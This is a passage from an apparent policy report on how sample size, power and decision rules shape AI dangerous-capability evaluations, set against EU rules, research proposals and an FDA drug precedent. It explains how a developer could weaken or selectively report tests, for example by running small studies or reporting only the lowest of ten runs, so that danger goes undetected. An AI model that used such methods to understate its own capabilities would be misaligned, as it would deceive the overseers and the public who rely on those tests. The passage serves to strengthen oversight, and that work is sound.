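Under proof of hazard, the verdict is "above" only if the study shows at the 5% level that the uplift is greater than zero. Under proof of safety, the verdict is "above" unless the study shows at the 5% level that the uplift is less than half a standard deviation. The table gives the expected cost, in millions of dollars, for a harmless model with no uplift and a dangerous one with an uplift of half a standard deviation.

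| People per arm | Proof of hazard, harmless model | Proof of hazard, dangerous model | Proof of safety, harmless model | Proof of safety, dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 6.2 | 14.2 | 19.2 |
| 25 | 1.5 | 11.5 | 9.5 | 19.5 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 17.1 | 4.9 | 20.0 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 21.4 | 2.6 | 21.0 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 22.9 | 3.1 | 22.0 |

Under proof of hazard, the smallest study, with ten people per arm, costs the developer least whether the model is harmless or dangerous, so the developer can prefer it without knowing or suspecting anything about the model. If the model is dangerous, moving to 100 people per arm raises the expected cost by about $15 million, nearly all of it from the greater chance of detecting the danger. Running no study would cost even less, so some outside pressure, such as a published promise to test, has to make the developer run one.

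Under the proof-of-safety rule, a developer with a harmless model does best with about 105 people per arm, because adding more costs more than it saves. At the same price per participant, the same developer would therefore choose a study ten times as large under this rule as under the other.

Mapstone (1995), in *Scalable Decision Rules for Environmental Impact Studies*, describes this incentive in the monitoring of building projects and factories. When the rate of false alarms is fixed at 5%, a company that is indifferent to the environment and wants to save money does best with a cheap, insensitive monitoring programme. Mapstone had reviewed many unpublished monitoring reports that found no impact. In nearly all of them, the chance of missing a change of 80% to 100% was at least 40%.

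Mapstone proposes tying the two error rates together, so that a company can have few false alarms only if its monitoring also misses few real impacts. If an AI developer had to set the two rates equal, a harmless model would be declared dangerous 29% of the time with ten people per arm and 4% of the time with 100. The developer of a harmless model would then choose about 85 people per arm. A developer that knew its model was dangerous would still prefer a small study, but a study with ten people per arm would detect the danger 71% of the time instead of 30%.

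### What economists say about tests run by interested parties

Economists have studied a related problem, in which a drug company runs the trial that a regulator uses to decide on approval. Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, considers companies that know more about their product than the regulator does and would profit from approval even if the product were useless. A company with a useless product will pay for a trial if the chance of being approved by luck, multiplied by the profit from approval, exceeds the trial's cost. The regulator can deter such a company by setting the significance level below the ratio of the cost to the profit. Tetenov's later version, *An economic theory of statistical testing* (2016), puts this ratio at around 15% for an average late-stage drug trial.

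A fixed 5% significance level can therefore be stricter than necessary for one product and too lenient for another. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a trial that costs $10 million. If an ineffective drug has a 5% chance of approval and approval is worth $100 million, the company loses $5 million on average by running the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, it gains $40 million on average.

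The same reasoning applies to the last column of the cost table. Under proof of safety, a dangerous model costs its developer $20 million if no study is run. A study with ten people per arm costs $200,000 and gives a 5% chance of avoiding that loss, an expected saving of $1 million, so it is worth running. Deterring this would require a significance level below 1% or a study with more than 50 people per arm. Proof of safety gives honest developers a reason to run large tests, but a developer with a dangerous model may still run a cheap one in the hope of passing by chance.

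*Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) studies a regulator who chooses the significance level that best balances wrong approvals against wrong rejections, knowing that companies will see the level before deciding whether to apply. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) extends the approach of Bates and colleagues to adaptive experiments.

All of these models put the burden of proof on the company that wants approval, so applying them to proof of hazard requires care. Tetenov points out that a 5% test is hard to justify without the need for deterrence. If errors are weighted by their size, a one-sided 5% test is the best cautious choice only for someone who minds a wrong acceptance about 102 times as much as an equally large wrong rejection. Someone who minds a wrong acceptance three times as much would use a level of about 34%.

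A strict significance level makes sense for drugs because people would submit an almost unlimited number of bad ideas if approval were easy. In a proof-of-hazard test for AI, the claim to be accepted is that a model is dangerous, so a 5% level treats a false alarm as about 100 times worse than a missed danger of the same size. Developers don't face large numbers of people who profit from false claims of danger, so Tetenov's justification for a strict level doesn't apply.

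An interested party can also influence a verdict by choosing which data to show. In *Strategic sample selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) ask whether the highest results from a larger batch are more or less informative than the same number of random ones. The answer depends on how the data are distributed, and selection can help the person judging. Suppose a developer runs a test ten times and reports only the lowest score. If scores follow a bell curve, the lowest of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the model's average score, but its own standard deviation is only 0.59 times that of a single score. A reader who knows the score is the lowest of ten can add back the 1.54 standard deviations and get a better estimate than one random run would give, but a reader who doesn't know will badly underestimate the model.

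### Competition between developers

The cost model has only one developer. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, consider what happens to testing when several compete. They place dangers on a scale from 0 to 10 and give each level a detection rate, which is higher where testers have invested more. The chance of missing that a model has crossed a threshold falls exponentially with the amount of testing between the threshold and the model's true level:

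chance of missing the crossing = exp(−sum of detection rate × distance)

Suppose the threshold is level 5 and a model has reached level 10. If the detection rate is 0.5 throughout, the chance of missing the crossing is exp(−2.5), or about 8%. If testers have neglected everything above level 6, so that the rate there is only 0.1, the chance rises to exp(−0.9), or about 41%.

Bova and colleagues then simulate a market in which developers fund tests generously at first and cut back as the rewards of releasing early grow. For a while, the early tests make estimates of danger more accurate. Then models become too capable for those tests, and just past the threshold the estimates fall far behind the actual danger. A government could easily conclude from the early results that the danger was well understood.

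The simulation shows how this could happen but isn't evidence that AI companies have behaved this way. Bova and colleagues take the decline in spending from earlier models of technology races, and their numbers are illustrative. Their evidence about real companies is tentative. For example, leading developers typically gave outside evaluators limited time, and METR tested OpenAI's o1 with far fewer resources than the level described as conservative in METR's own example protocol.

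Competition can weaken tests even if every developer would prefer strong ones, because a company that waits for a long trial may lose customers to one that doesn't. Bova and colleagues also describe how staff facing a deadline may dismiss an early warning as a false positive and then put their remaining effort into justifying the dismissal. They may sincerely believe that they are correcting a mistake.

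### Ordinary reasons for small samples

Small samples are also common among researchers with no model to sell. RAND had no product whose release depended on the result, yet its main analysis compared only 12 teams. Hong and colleagues planned for adequate power, but far fewer people completed the work than they expected. Since honest and self-interested researchers both often run small studies, we can't infer much about researchers' motives from the size of a study.

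Time is a serious constraint. A trial as long as that of Hong and colleagues would often produce results only when the developer was about to replace the tested model.

Some tests need people with rare expertise. Anthropic's panel for Mythos 5.1 had three chemistry experts, and a company can't quickly find thirty who know enough about chemical weapons to judge a new one. Novices are easier to recruit, as Amazon's study showed.

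Ethical concerns are another reason for small samples. OpenAI, for example, has worried about spreading knowledge of biological weapons. Ethics boards, which usually have to approve research on human volunteers, may share that worry and add to the delay. However, a study too small to answer its question still exposes people to dangerous knowledge and produces less useful evidence.

These explanations are plausible, but cost and time partly depend on the incentive. Developers choose their own release dates, and whether a trial is "too expensive" depends on what its result is worth to them. In the cost model, a trial with 105 people per arm is a good investment under proof of safety but a waste of money under proof of hazard. The scarcity of experts and the risk of spreading knowledge are more independent of the incentive because they would limit a study under either rule.

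### Evidence that developers don't simply want weak tests

Some developers have acted against the incentive. Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 without proof that the model had crossed the threshold requiring them, and OpenAI did something similar with Astra. A company trying to exploit the uncertainty would have waited for proof. These decisions also changed the incentive, because once a developer has applied the safeguards, a larger study can only help the developer justify removing them.

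The industry also helped pay for the largest laboratory trial, through the Frontier Model Forum. This shows that developers will fund a serious study, at least when they share the cost and no single release depends on the result.

Amazon's study is better evidence, because the company paid for a large test of its own unreleased model and published an unfavourable result. Even with a study that large, Amazon's strict rule would often have missed an uplift close to the threshold. A developer that wanted a lenient verdict could get one by using a strict rule or a vaguely worded threshold, so the number of participants is only a partial check on its motives.

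A weak test can also hurt the developer. Marcus publicly criticized OpenAI's study of GPT-4, and outside researchers objected that Anthropic had relied on too few experts. Small studies that find an effect tend to exaggerate it, so a developer may overestimate the danger and adopt stronger safeguards than it needs. A developer that misses a real danger may have to pay for the harm.

Such a loss can reverse the incentive. Suppose the developer in the cost model would itself lose $40 million on average if a dangerous model passed, for instance because it faced a 1% chance of a $4 billion loss. If it knew the model was dangerous but still had to follow the test result under proof of hazard, its expected cost would be $34 million with ten people per arm and $23 million with 100. It would then prefer about 105 people per arm, the same number as the developer of a harmless model under proof of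 safety. If it thought there was only a 10% chance that the model was dangerous, it would choose just under 40.

The main uncertainty in the incentive argument is how large that loss is for real developers. Mapstone thought that companies had good reason to support rigorous monitoring, because it is probably easier to prove that a project did damage than that a regulator stopped it unnecessarily. AI developers may feel less of this pressure if nobody can establish whether an attacker needed the model. Most of the harm in a catastrophe would also fall on other people, and a company can't pay out more than it owns.

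A mistaken judgement of safety can eventually ruin those who first profit from it, as happened with Canada's northern cod. Hilborn and Peterman report that scientists overestimated the stock in the 1980s and forecast large sustainable catches, which led to a new offshore fishery. By the time the scientists corrected their estimates, managers could not reduce catches fast enough to prevent the stock's collapse. The fishing industry's strong long-term interest in accurate surveys did not protect it.

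### Is there evidence of deliberate choice?

No source on these trials and verdicts documents a developer choosing a small sample to avoid an unwelcome result. Even Marcus, who thought OpenAI had hidden a real effect, blamed inexperience. OpenAI had published the footnote that made the criticism possible, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to conceal the effect.

This is only weak evidence that deliberate choice never happens. The records most likely to reveal it, such as emails about how many people to recruit, are seldom public. A developer could also keep its tests small for years out of habit, because under proof of hazard a small test rarely causes trouble that would make anyone ask for a bigger one.

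Outsiders could still compare the sample sizes a developer uses for different kinds of test. Ordinary explanations for small samples would be less convincing if the developer regularly used large samples to show that its models were useful and small ones to check whether they were dangerous, even when both kinds of test cost about the same and required similar people. It would be stronger evidence of intent if the developer suddenly cut a study's size after a worrying pilot result, provided that it had recorded the original plan.

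## What must developers report about error bars and power?

Outsiders can compare developers' sample sizes only if the developers publish them. European Union law requires developers of the most capable models to test them, but only a voluntary code mentions statistical power, as one example of how a developer might show that a test is rigorous. Researchers have proposed much more specific rules, but developers don't have to follow them.

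### The EU's law and its code of practice

Article 55(1) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to evaluate them with methods that reflect the state of the art. The article sets no sample size or significance level. The details are in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Signing it is voluntary, and according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a company may comply with the Act in other ways. The Act's rules for these models took effect in August 2025. The European Commission was due to gain powers to enforce them a year later, for example by demanding information or recalling a model.

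Signatories of the Code of Practice promise to run their evaluations with "high scientific and technical rigour". This includes internal validity, which means that the results are as accurate as possible in the test setting and free of flaws that could undermine them. Under the Code's glossary, a developer may show internal validity through "large enough sample sizes; measuring statistical significance and statistical power". The same list includes many other methods, such as blinding the graders or repeating the evaluation under different conditions, and does not define "large enough". A developer could therefore claim to have met the standard without calculating a test's power. That claim would be weak for a very small study, because low power can undermine its results.

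Before releasing a model, signatories must send the Commission's AI Office a report that gives all the evaluation results that matter for understanding the model's risks and explains how they ran and scored each test. The report must cover uncertainties about how people will use the model, but it need not include confidence intervals or power calculations. Outsiders may see much less, because signatories commit to publishing only summaries, and only where necessary.

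The report must also contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These help readers judge what the test was like, but they are too few to show how often a model behaves in a particular way. If a model gives a dangerous answer 10% of the time, there is a 59% chance that five random samples will include no dangerous answers. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and with 29 it would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer.

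The Code of Practice is more specific about time, describing at least 20 business days, from design to analysis, as appropriate for most evaluations. That minimum may be enough for a set of questions, but it is half the length of the eight-week laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues ran.

Imprecise tests could make one exemption easier to get. Signatories may skip outside evaluation of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one whose risks they have already found acceptable. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant light-weight benchmarks, "within a negligible margin of error". Suppose the old model's true success rate is 45% and the new model's is 55%. If their results are independent, the new model will score no higher than the old one about 9% of the time on a 100-question test, and about 32% of the time on a 20-question test. Using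 several benchmarks would make this mistake less likely. Signatories must also leave a safety margin wide enough to allow for measurement error, and widening that margin for smaller tests would solve the problem.

Researchers' proposals could gain some legal force through the Code. Signatories promise evaluations that are at least "state of the art", which the glossary defines as going beyond best practice. If the best evaluators routinely published power analyses, a developer that left them out would find it harder to argue that it had kept its promise. Signatories must also update their report when new developments suggest that their risk assessment was materially inaccurate, so a developer might have to revisit a conclusion it drew from a small trial if a large one cast doubt on it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that these rules may influence expectations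 of AI developers elsewhere in the world.

### Official guidance for evaluators

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes from nine countries and the EU, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to advise outside evaluators on tests that a computer can grade. The advice builds on NIST AI 800-2, guidance from the US standards agency. The network explains that the number of items affects a test's power, which evaluators can check with a power analysis. It says they should choose a number of items and trials that will "balance statistical power against budget constraints".

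This is sensible advice for its intended readers, who often have little money and mostly run tests that someone else has written. It would work less well for a developer testing its own model. A developer that loses money whenever it finds a danger may sincerely conclude that a small test strikes the right balance, and it can cite its budget to justify almost any sample size unless someone also sets a minimum power.

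The International Network's guidance doesn't cover uplift studies or how to interpret results. For uplift studies, it refers readers to RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), which draws on practice in psychology, economics, biology and other fields. Both documents are advisory, and developers face no penalty for ignoring them.

### A standard for reporting chemical and biological tests

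McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for what developers should disclose about benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and settled on 28 criteria. An outside reader can give a developer's report a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion.

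A developer gets credit for sample size only if it states how many different items the model attempted. If those items came from a longer test, full credit also requires the developer to state that test's length and explain how it chose the items. For uncertainty, a developer gets half a point for publishing a confidence interval or similar measure with the score, and a full point if it also states how many times the model took the whole test.

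The number of runs is especially important when a developer reports the model's best score. McCaslin and colleagues expect the average and the maximum to be the most informative figures in most cases, because a single dangerous answer could do serious harm. In their example, an invented model averages 47.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points. If its scores follow a bell curve, the best of three runs will be about 54% on average and the best of ten about 60%. A developer could make the maximum look less alarming by stopping after three runs, but a reader who knows the number of runs can allow for this.

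The same example also shows how an interval can be too narrow. It gives a 95% interval from 42.1% to 52.5%, based on ten runs. Variation between runs would by itself produce almost the same interval:

1.96 × 8.2/√10 = 5.1 points on each side

The interval therefore seems to leave out the variation between the 48 questions in the example test. If the model's success rates on these questions are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, allowing for that variation widens the interval to roughly 38% to 57%. A threshold of 55% would be above the narrow interval but inside the wider one. McCaslin and colleagues mostly let evaluators choose a suitable measure of uncertainty, so a report could probably earn full credit with either interval.

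Developers often compare a model with human experts who took the same test, so the threshold can have its own error bars. In the example, 15 experts average 62%, with an interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. A model that scored 55% would look less able than the experts, even though a larger group of experts might have averaged only 52%. For full credit, a developer must also report the uncertainty in the human score. According to McCaslin and colleagues, small groups have often made such comparisons unreliable, and evaluators should ideally use a power calculation to decide how many experts to recruit.

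Meeting these criteria takes a developer little work, since many of them require only a few sentences. Developers sometimes have good reasons to keep details of a biological test secret, and the standard lets them show those details to an independent body that vouches for them. But an attacker seems unlikely to benefit from knowing the number of questions in a test or the width of an interval.

STREAM grades how well developers report their tests, not how good the tests are, so a developer could earn full credit on sample size and uncertainty for a 20-question test with very little power. The standard doesn't fully cover uplift studies, but an appendix offers preliminary advice based on interviews with people who have run them. The interviewees noted that cost may force evaluators to use small samples. In that case, reports should be clear about what the study "does and doesn't have sufficient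 power to show".

McCaslin and colleagues tried their criteria on several published reports and had five people grade two of them. They wanted to make the wording clear and consistent, not to rank companies. The graded report they print as an example is invented. They find that many published reports omit basic information about how developers ran their tests, and they cite earlier work, including Miller's, for the claim that companies often leave out key numbers.

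The uplift studies described earlier also vary in how much they report. Amazon and Meta left out figures that readers need to calculate the power of their tests, while Hong and colleagues published even the assumptions behind their sample size.

### Proposed rules for uplift studies

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets out 33 guidelines for studies that compare people with and without access to AI. Under these guidelines, researchers should report every effect with a 95% confidence interval and use a power analysis to choose their sample size. Before the study begins, they should write down its minimum detectable effect and how large an effect would need to be to matter in practice. They should also disclose any support from AI companies, including free access to models.

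The guidelines also cover claims about particular kinds of people, such as whether AI helps those with laboratory experience more than it helps beginners. Detecting such a difference takes about four times as many participants as detecting AI's overall effect, and researchers whose sample is too small for this should say so.

A power figure means little without a description of the test behind it, as one of the paper's own examples shows. An appendix warns that a study with 30 people per arm has "less than 20% power" to detect an effect of 0.4 standard deviations. The standard calculation gives a different answer for each kind of test:

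| Test | Power with 30 people per arm |
|---|---|
| One-sided, 5% level | about 45% |
| Two-sided, 5% level | about 33% |
| Two-sided, 0.5% level | about 10% |

The warning is correct at the 0.5% significance level that the guidelines set for new claims, but too pessimistic at the usual 5% level. A developer who reports that a study had 80% power should therefore also state the effect size, the significance level and whether the test was one-sided. When researchers have no better information, the guidelines suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of that size with 80% power at the 0.5% level requires roughly 170 to 300 people per arm.

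Nobody enforces these rules either. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* describes them as a starting point that still needs expert review and pilot testing. Its model for adoption is a set of open-science guidelines that a committee proposed in 2015 and that thousands of journals and other organisations adopted over the next decade. AI developers may not follow the same path, because they publish their own system cards and don't need a journal to accept them. Adoption over a decade would also be slow for a field that changes this quickly.

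The most specific statistical demands come from the documents with the least power behind them:

| Document | Status | What it asks for | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55(1) | law | state-of-the-art evaluations, with no statistical minimum | the European Commission |
| Code of Practice | voluntary way to comply with the Act | rigorous evaluations, with sample size and power as examples of how to show this | the Commission, through the Act |
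| International Network | official guidance | a balance between power and budget | nobody |
| McCaslin and colleagues | researchers' proposal | number of items and runs, with a measure of uncertainty | nobody, though outsiders can grade reports |
| *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* | researchers' proposal | power analysis, minimum detectable effect and confidence intervals | nobody |

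### Why error bars don't settle who bears the doubt

Even perfect reporting doesn't by itself change who bears the risk if a verdict is wrong. For example, a developer might test a model on 20 practice networks, with a threshold of 50%, and publish a result of 12 successes with a 95% interval from 39% to 78%. Readers can see that the model may be far above the threshold. Under a proof-of-hazard rule, the developer still treats the model as below it and doesn't apply the stronger safeguards. If that verdict is wrong, the public bears most of the risk.

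Publishing the interval may still improve the developer's behaviour. Marcus used OpenAI's footnote about its Bonferroni correction as evidence when he publicly attacked the company's conclusion, and a company that expects such criticism has a reason to run a larger test next time. This pressure works only if critics notice the problem and the company cares what they think of it.

STREAM also asks developers which results would have changed their conclusion, and whether they registered this beforehand. This makes the decision rule public, but developers can earn full credit whatever the rule is. In the worked example, an invented developer uses a proof-of-hazard rule, raising its model's risk level only if at least three of five conditions hold, one of which is an uplift of 30 percentage points or more. If the model is dangerous but each test has only a 30% chance of meeting its condition,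 and the tests are independent, at least three will do so about 16% of the time. The developer will therefore usually leave the risk level unchanged, even though it reports everything correctly.

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to counting uncertainty against the developer. Signatories may proceed with a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable. They must include a safety margin that accounts for uncertainties in their assessment, and describe this margin in their report to the AI Office. A developer could meet the requirement by treating the upper end of the confidence interval as the model's ability. With a threshold of 50%, a model that solved 45 of 100 tasks would then fail because its interval reaches 55%, while a model that solved 450 of 1,000 would pass because its interval reaches only 48%. Like a proof-of-safety rule, this would give developers a reason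 to run larger tests.

But signatories have promised only a margin "appropriate for the systemic risk". A developer could instead choose a fixed margin of five percentage points, whatever the size of its test, and clear the model that solved 45 of 100 tasks. The AI Office would then have to decide whether five points was enough for a test that small.

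## How large should a dangerous-capability test have to be?

A regulator could avoid arguing about the size of each test by setting a minimum in advance. The minimum could be a fixed number of participants or items, a given power to detect an effect of a given size, or a limit on the confidence interval. These rules can require very different sample sizes for the same study, and they differ in whom an unclear result counts against.

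### Three kinds of minimum

A fixed sample size is the easiest rule to check, but the same size can be enough for one test and too small for another. Suppose every uplift study must have 100 people per arm. If 20% of people succeed at the task without AI, a one-sided 5% test has 93% power to detect a doubling. If only 5% succeed, its power is 38%. Both studies follow the rule, but the second would usually miss a doubling. Fixing the number of questions in a question set causes the same problem. A hundred failures in a row rule out success rates above 3%, which is more than enough if the threshold is 50% but not if it is 1%.

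Requiring a stated power solves this in theory, because a developer that expects fewer successes must recruit more people. But someone has to guess the base rate first, and Hong and colleagues' guess for their laboratory trial was almost three times too high. A developer whose guess was equally far off would still comply with the rule.

The third option is to judge the interval after the study. A regulator might require the upper end of the 95% interval for the risk ratio to lie below some limit *L*. If AI makes no difference, the developer has a 90% chance of meeting this requirement when the number of people per arm is about

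*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² × (1 − *b*)/(*b* × (ln *L*)²)

where *b* is the base rate. The table compares the three requirements.

| Requirement | People per arm, base rate 20% | People per arm, base rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | 100 | 100 |
| 90% power to detect a doubling | 89 | 474 |
| Upper limit of the risk ratio below 2 | 175 | 831 |

An upper limit is the most demanding of the three, and the only one under which an unclear result counts against the developer. If successes are rarer than expected, the interval widens and the developer has to recruit more people or treat the model as dangerous.

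A regulator could limit the width of the interval instead, but the required sample size would then depend heavily on the choice of units. To estimate the uplift to within 5 percentage points either way, a study needs about 490 people per arm at a base rate of 20% and only 146 at a base rate of 5%. This reverses the order in the table because an increase of 5 points is small relative to a base rate of 20% but doubles a base rate of 5%. Even a narrow interval can include the threshold, so limiting the width doesn't guarantee a clear verdict.

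An upper limit therefore seems the best basis for a verdict. Developers would still need a power calculation to plan a study that can meet it, and a fixed sample size is useful mainly as a minimum.

### Which effect should a study be able to detect?

As mentioned earlier, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* asks for 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would raise safety concerns. It gives a fivefold uplift as an example but doesn't calculate how many people this would take. For one-sided 5% tests, the numbers are roughly these:

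| Uplift to detect with 95% power | People per arm, base rate 20% | People per arm, base rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 7 | 67 |
| 3 times | 30 | 193 |
| 2 times | 111 | 598 |
| 1.5 times | 404 | 2,027 |

At a base rate of 20%, a fivefold uplift means everyone with AI succeeds, so seven people per arm are enough. That figure comes from Fisher's exact test, because the usual approximation is unreliable when everyone in an arm succeeds. At any higher base rate, a fivefold uplift in the success rate is impossible, so no model could meet a danger threshold defined that way.

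At a base rate of 5%, detecting a twofold uplift requires a sample nine times as large as detecting a fivefold uplift. The trial by Hong and colleagues was large enough to meet the 95% standard for a fivefold uplift, even at the low base rate it found. To meet the same standard for a twofold uplift, it would have needed about 440 people per arm instead of 76.

Besides equivalence tests, the paper recommends lenient corrections for multiple comparisons, which help but matter less than the choice of effect. A study with 111 people per arm would have 95% power to detect an increase from 20% to 40%. A Bonferroni correction for five outcomes would reduce that to 83%, and restoring it to 95% would take about 163 people per arm.

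A fivefold uplift looks too large to be the smallest effect of concern. When the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues imagined an uplift of that size, their median estimate of the chance of a very large outbreak was more than three times as high as after they saw the real result. Concern should begin at a much smaller increase. The uplift ratios that *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* collects from earlier studies are all 2.5 or lower, yet one of those studies contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stronger safeguards.

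The ratio is also unstable when few people succeed without AI. If nobody in the control arm succeeds, any success with AI makes the ratio infinite, which the paper treats as a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the highest level of scrutiny. If 5% of people would succeed without AI, a control arm of ten people will have no successes about 60% of the time, compared with 2% of the time for a control arm of 76.

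A developer shouldn't decide alone how large an effect its test is designed to detect. If each participant costs $10,000, as in the cost model described earlier, planning for a fivefold uplift instead of a doubling saves more than $10 million at a base rate of 5%, and the developer can still advertise 95% power. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes that regulators set the uplift ratios that trigger a review, and that national AI safety institutes register study plans confidentially and review the methods before anyone collects data. Developers know more about their models, but that knowledge doesn't determine how much added risk to the public is acceptable.

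These sample sizes assume that everyone follows the rules. McCaslin and colleagues warn that people in the control arm may use commercial AI tools after hours. If a fifth of them did and gained as much as the AI arm, the measured uplift would shrink by a fifth, and the study would need about 56% more people to keep the same power. Drug trials have a similar problem. In a trial of fenofibrate with 9,795 patients, 17% of the placebo group started taking other lipid-lowering drugs, compared with 8% of the treated group. Hirshberg and Katz write in *Cardiovascular Outcome Studies With Novel Antidiabetes Agents* that this may have contributed to the trial's failure to show a benefit.

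### A precedent from diabetes drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set an upper limit of this kind in 2008. Until then, a company could get a diabetes drug approved by showing that it lowered blood sugar. *Impact of Regulatory Guidance on Evaluating Cardiovascular Risk of New Glucose-Lowering Therapies* (Granger and Sharma, 2020) gives the usual requirement as 300 to 600 patients treated for six months and 100 treated for a year. In 2007, an analysis that combined about forty small trials suggested that rosiglitazone, a widely used diabetes drug, raised the risk of heart attack by 43%, and the resulting controversy reached Congress.

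The FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), a guidance document for drug companies, limited how much a new diabetes drug could raise the risk of heart attack, stroke or death from heart disease. Companies had to compare patients on the drug with a control group. Before approval, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio had to be below 1.8. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company generally had to run another trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3. The FDA added that an estimate of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper end was below 1.8, because that result would be statistically significant evidence of harm.

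The formula for uplift studies also explains the size of these trials. When events are rare, 1 − *b* is close to 1, and the two groups together need about 42/(ln *L*)² events. That gives 122 events for a limit of 1.8 and about 610 for a limit of 1.3. One trial meant to meet the first limit was designed for at least 122 events, and Hirshberg and Katz cite a proposal of about 600 to 700 for the second.

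Earlier trials had far too few heart events. FDA (2018), a briefing for the agency's advisers, compares the number of heart events in three drugs' original applications with the number in the later trials. The last two columns show the upper limit each total would give if the events were split evenly between two groups of equal size.

| Drug | Events in the original application | Events in the later trial | Upper limit, original | Upper limit, later |
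|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saxagliptin | 40 | 1,222 | 1.9 | 1.12 |
| Liraglutide | 38 | 1,302 | 1.9 | 1.11 |
| Alogliptin | 18 | 621 | 2.5 | 1.17 |

The guidance was not legally binding, but companies needed the FDA's approval and could not get it with an underpowered study, as *Current perspectives on cardiovascular outcome trials in diabetes* points out. In practice, every new kind of diabetes drug went through a dedicated heart trial, according to *More Than 7 Years of Hindsight* (Regier, Venkat and Close, 2016). These trials typically enrolled 5,000 to 15,000 people. Hirshberg and Katz, who worked for the drug company AstraZeneca, wrote that the trials cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Regier and colleagues report that at least one major manufacturer left the field and that others cut their investment because of the high costs.

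All eight trials that had finished by October 2018 found no excess of heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease, the risks they were built to measure, and some found a reduction. Empagliflozin, for example, cut deaths from heart disease by 38%. The FDA had also become much less concerned about rosiglitazone by then. Critics asked why every company should pay for such a trial when none had found the danger.

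Eight clean results are weaker evidence than they seem. They are compatible with up to 31% of such drugs being harmful, using the exact version of the rule of three at 95% confidence. The testing requirement may also have led companies to abandon risky drugs early, which completed trials would not show.

The large trials also found harms they weren't designed to detect. Patients on saxagliptin were 27% more likely to be hospitalized for heart failure (95% interval 7% to 51%). In the smaller trial of alogliptin, a related drug, the estimated increase was 19%, but the interval ran from a 10% reduction to a 58% increase, so the result was not statistically significant. Someone who saw only the smaller trial could easily have taken it as evidence that alogliptin was safe.

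In 2018 the FDA's advisers voted 10 to 9 to keep requiring that an unacceptable heart risk be ruled out for every new diabetes drug, though AJMC's *Narrow vote calls for keeping drug safety trials but many see changes* reports that advisers on both sides called for changes. The FDA's draft guidance *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020) then withdrew the requirement, which dated from 2008. It noted that none of the trials had found a higher risk of the heart problems they targeted, and that the advisers wanted trials after approval only for drugs that had shown signs of danger in earlier trials.

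The draft replaced the upper limit with fixed numbers, including at least 4,000 patient-years of treatment and 1,500 patients treated for a year or more. Drug companies called the 4,000 patient-years unnecessarily large and unjustified, according to Pink Sheet's *Diabetes Drugs*. A fixed minimum also doesn't guarantee a precise result, because precision depends on how many patients have heart events. If the control group is the same size and 2% of patients a year have a heart event, the two groups will have about 160 events, giving an upper limit of about 1.36 when the groups do equally well. If only 0.5% do, there will be about 40 events and the limit will be 1.86, much as it was for saxagliptin before 2008. The draft partly deals with this by letting the FDA ask for a minimum number of events when a particular drug raises a concern.

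AI regulators would find the 2008 rule's two stages easier to copy and more useful than its numerical limits. At a base rate of 5%, an uplift study would need about 1,160 people per arm to meet a limit of 1.8 and about 5,800 to meet 1.3. A developer might have to meet a loose limit before giving a model to a few trusted customers, and a tighter one before releasing it to everyone. The FDA later relaxed its limit after several large trials had come out well. Nobody has yet run a comparable series of uplift studies, so the FDA's revision doesn't count strongly against such a rule for AI.

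### More power from the same number of people

In its 2008 guidance, the FDA also told companies to include patients at high risk of heart disease, because these patients would have more events. A developer could similarly recruit people with some laboratory experience, who succeed more often than complete novices, but the result would then apply to a different group. Several experts whom Regier and colleagues interviewed criticized the diabetes trials for this reason.

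A study can need far fewer people if it records a full score instead of only success or failure. Suppose people's scores follow a bell curve, the top 5% of the control arm complete the task, and AI raises everyone's score by half a standard deviation. The success rate then rises from 5% to 12.6%. For 80% power, a study that records only success or failure needs about 170 people per arm, while one that records the full score needs 50. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends dividing a task into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one, so that everyone provides data on every step. The paper also recommends tasks that hardly anyone can complete without AI. Segments are especially helpful for these tasks because a doubling of the success rate is very hard to detect when it starts so low. The drawback, as with partial progress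 in the trial by Hong and colleagues, is that the average score can rise even if AI helps only with the easy steps.

**Using each person as their own control**, as Meta did, largely cancels out differences in talent. If people's scores with and without AI have a correlation of 0.5, testing about 25 people both ways gives the same statistical power as splitting 100 people into two arms of 50. However, each person must do two tasks of equal difficulty, and people who start with AI can't unlearn what it taught them. In an eight-week laboratory trial, each volunteer would also have to take part for sixteen weeks instead of eight.

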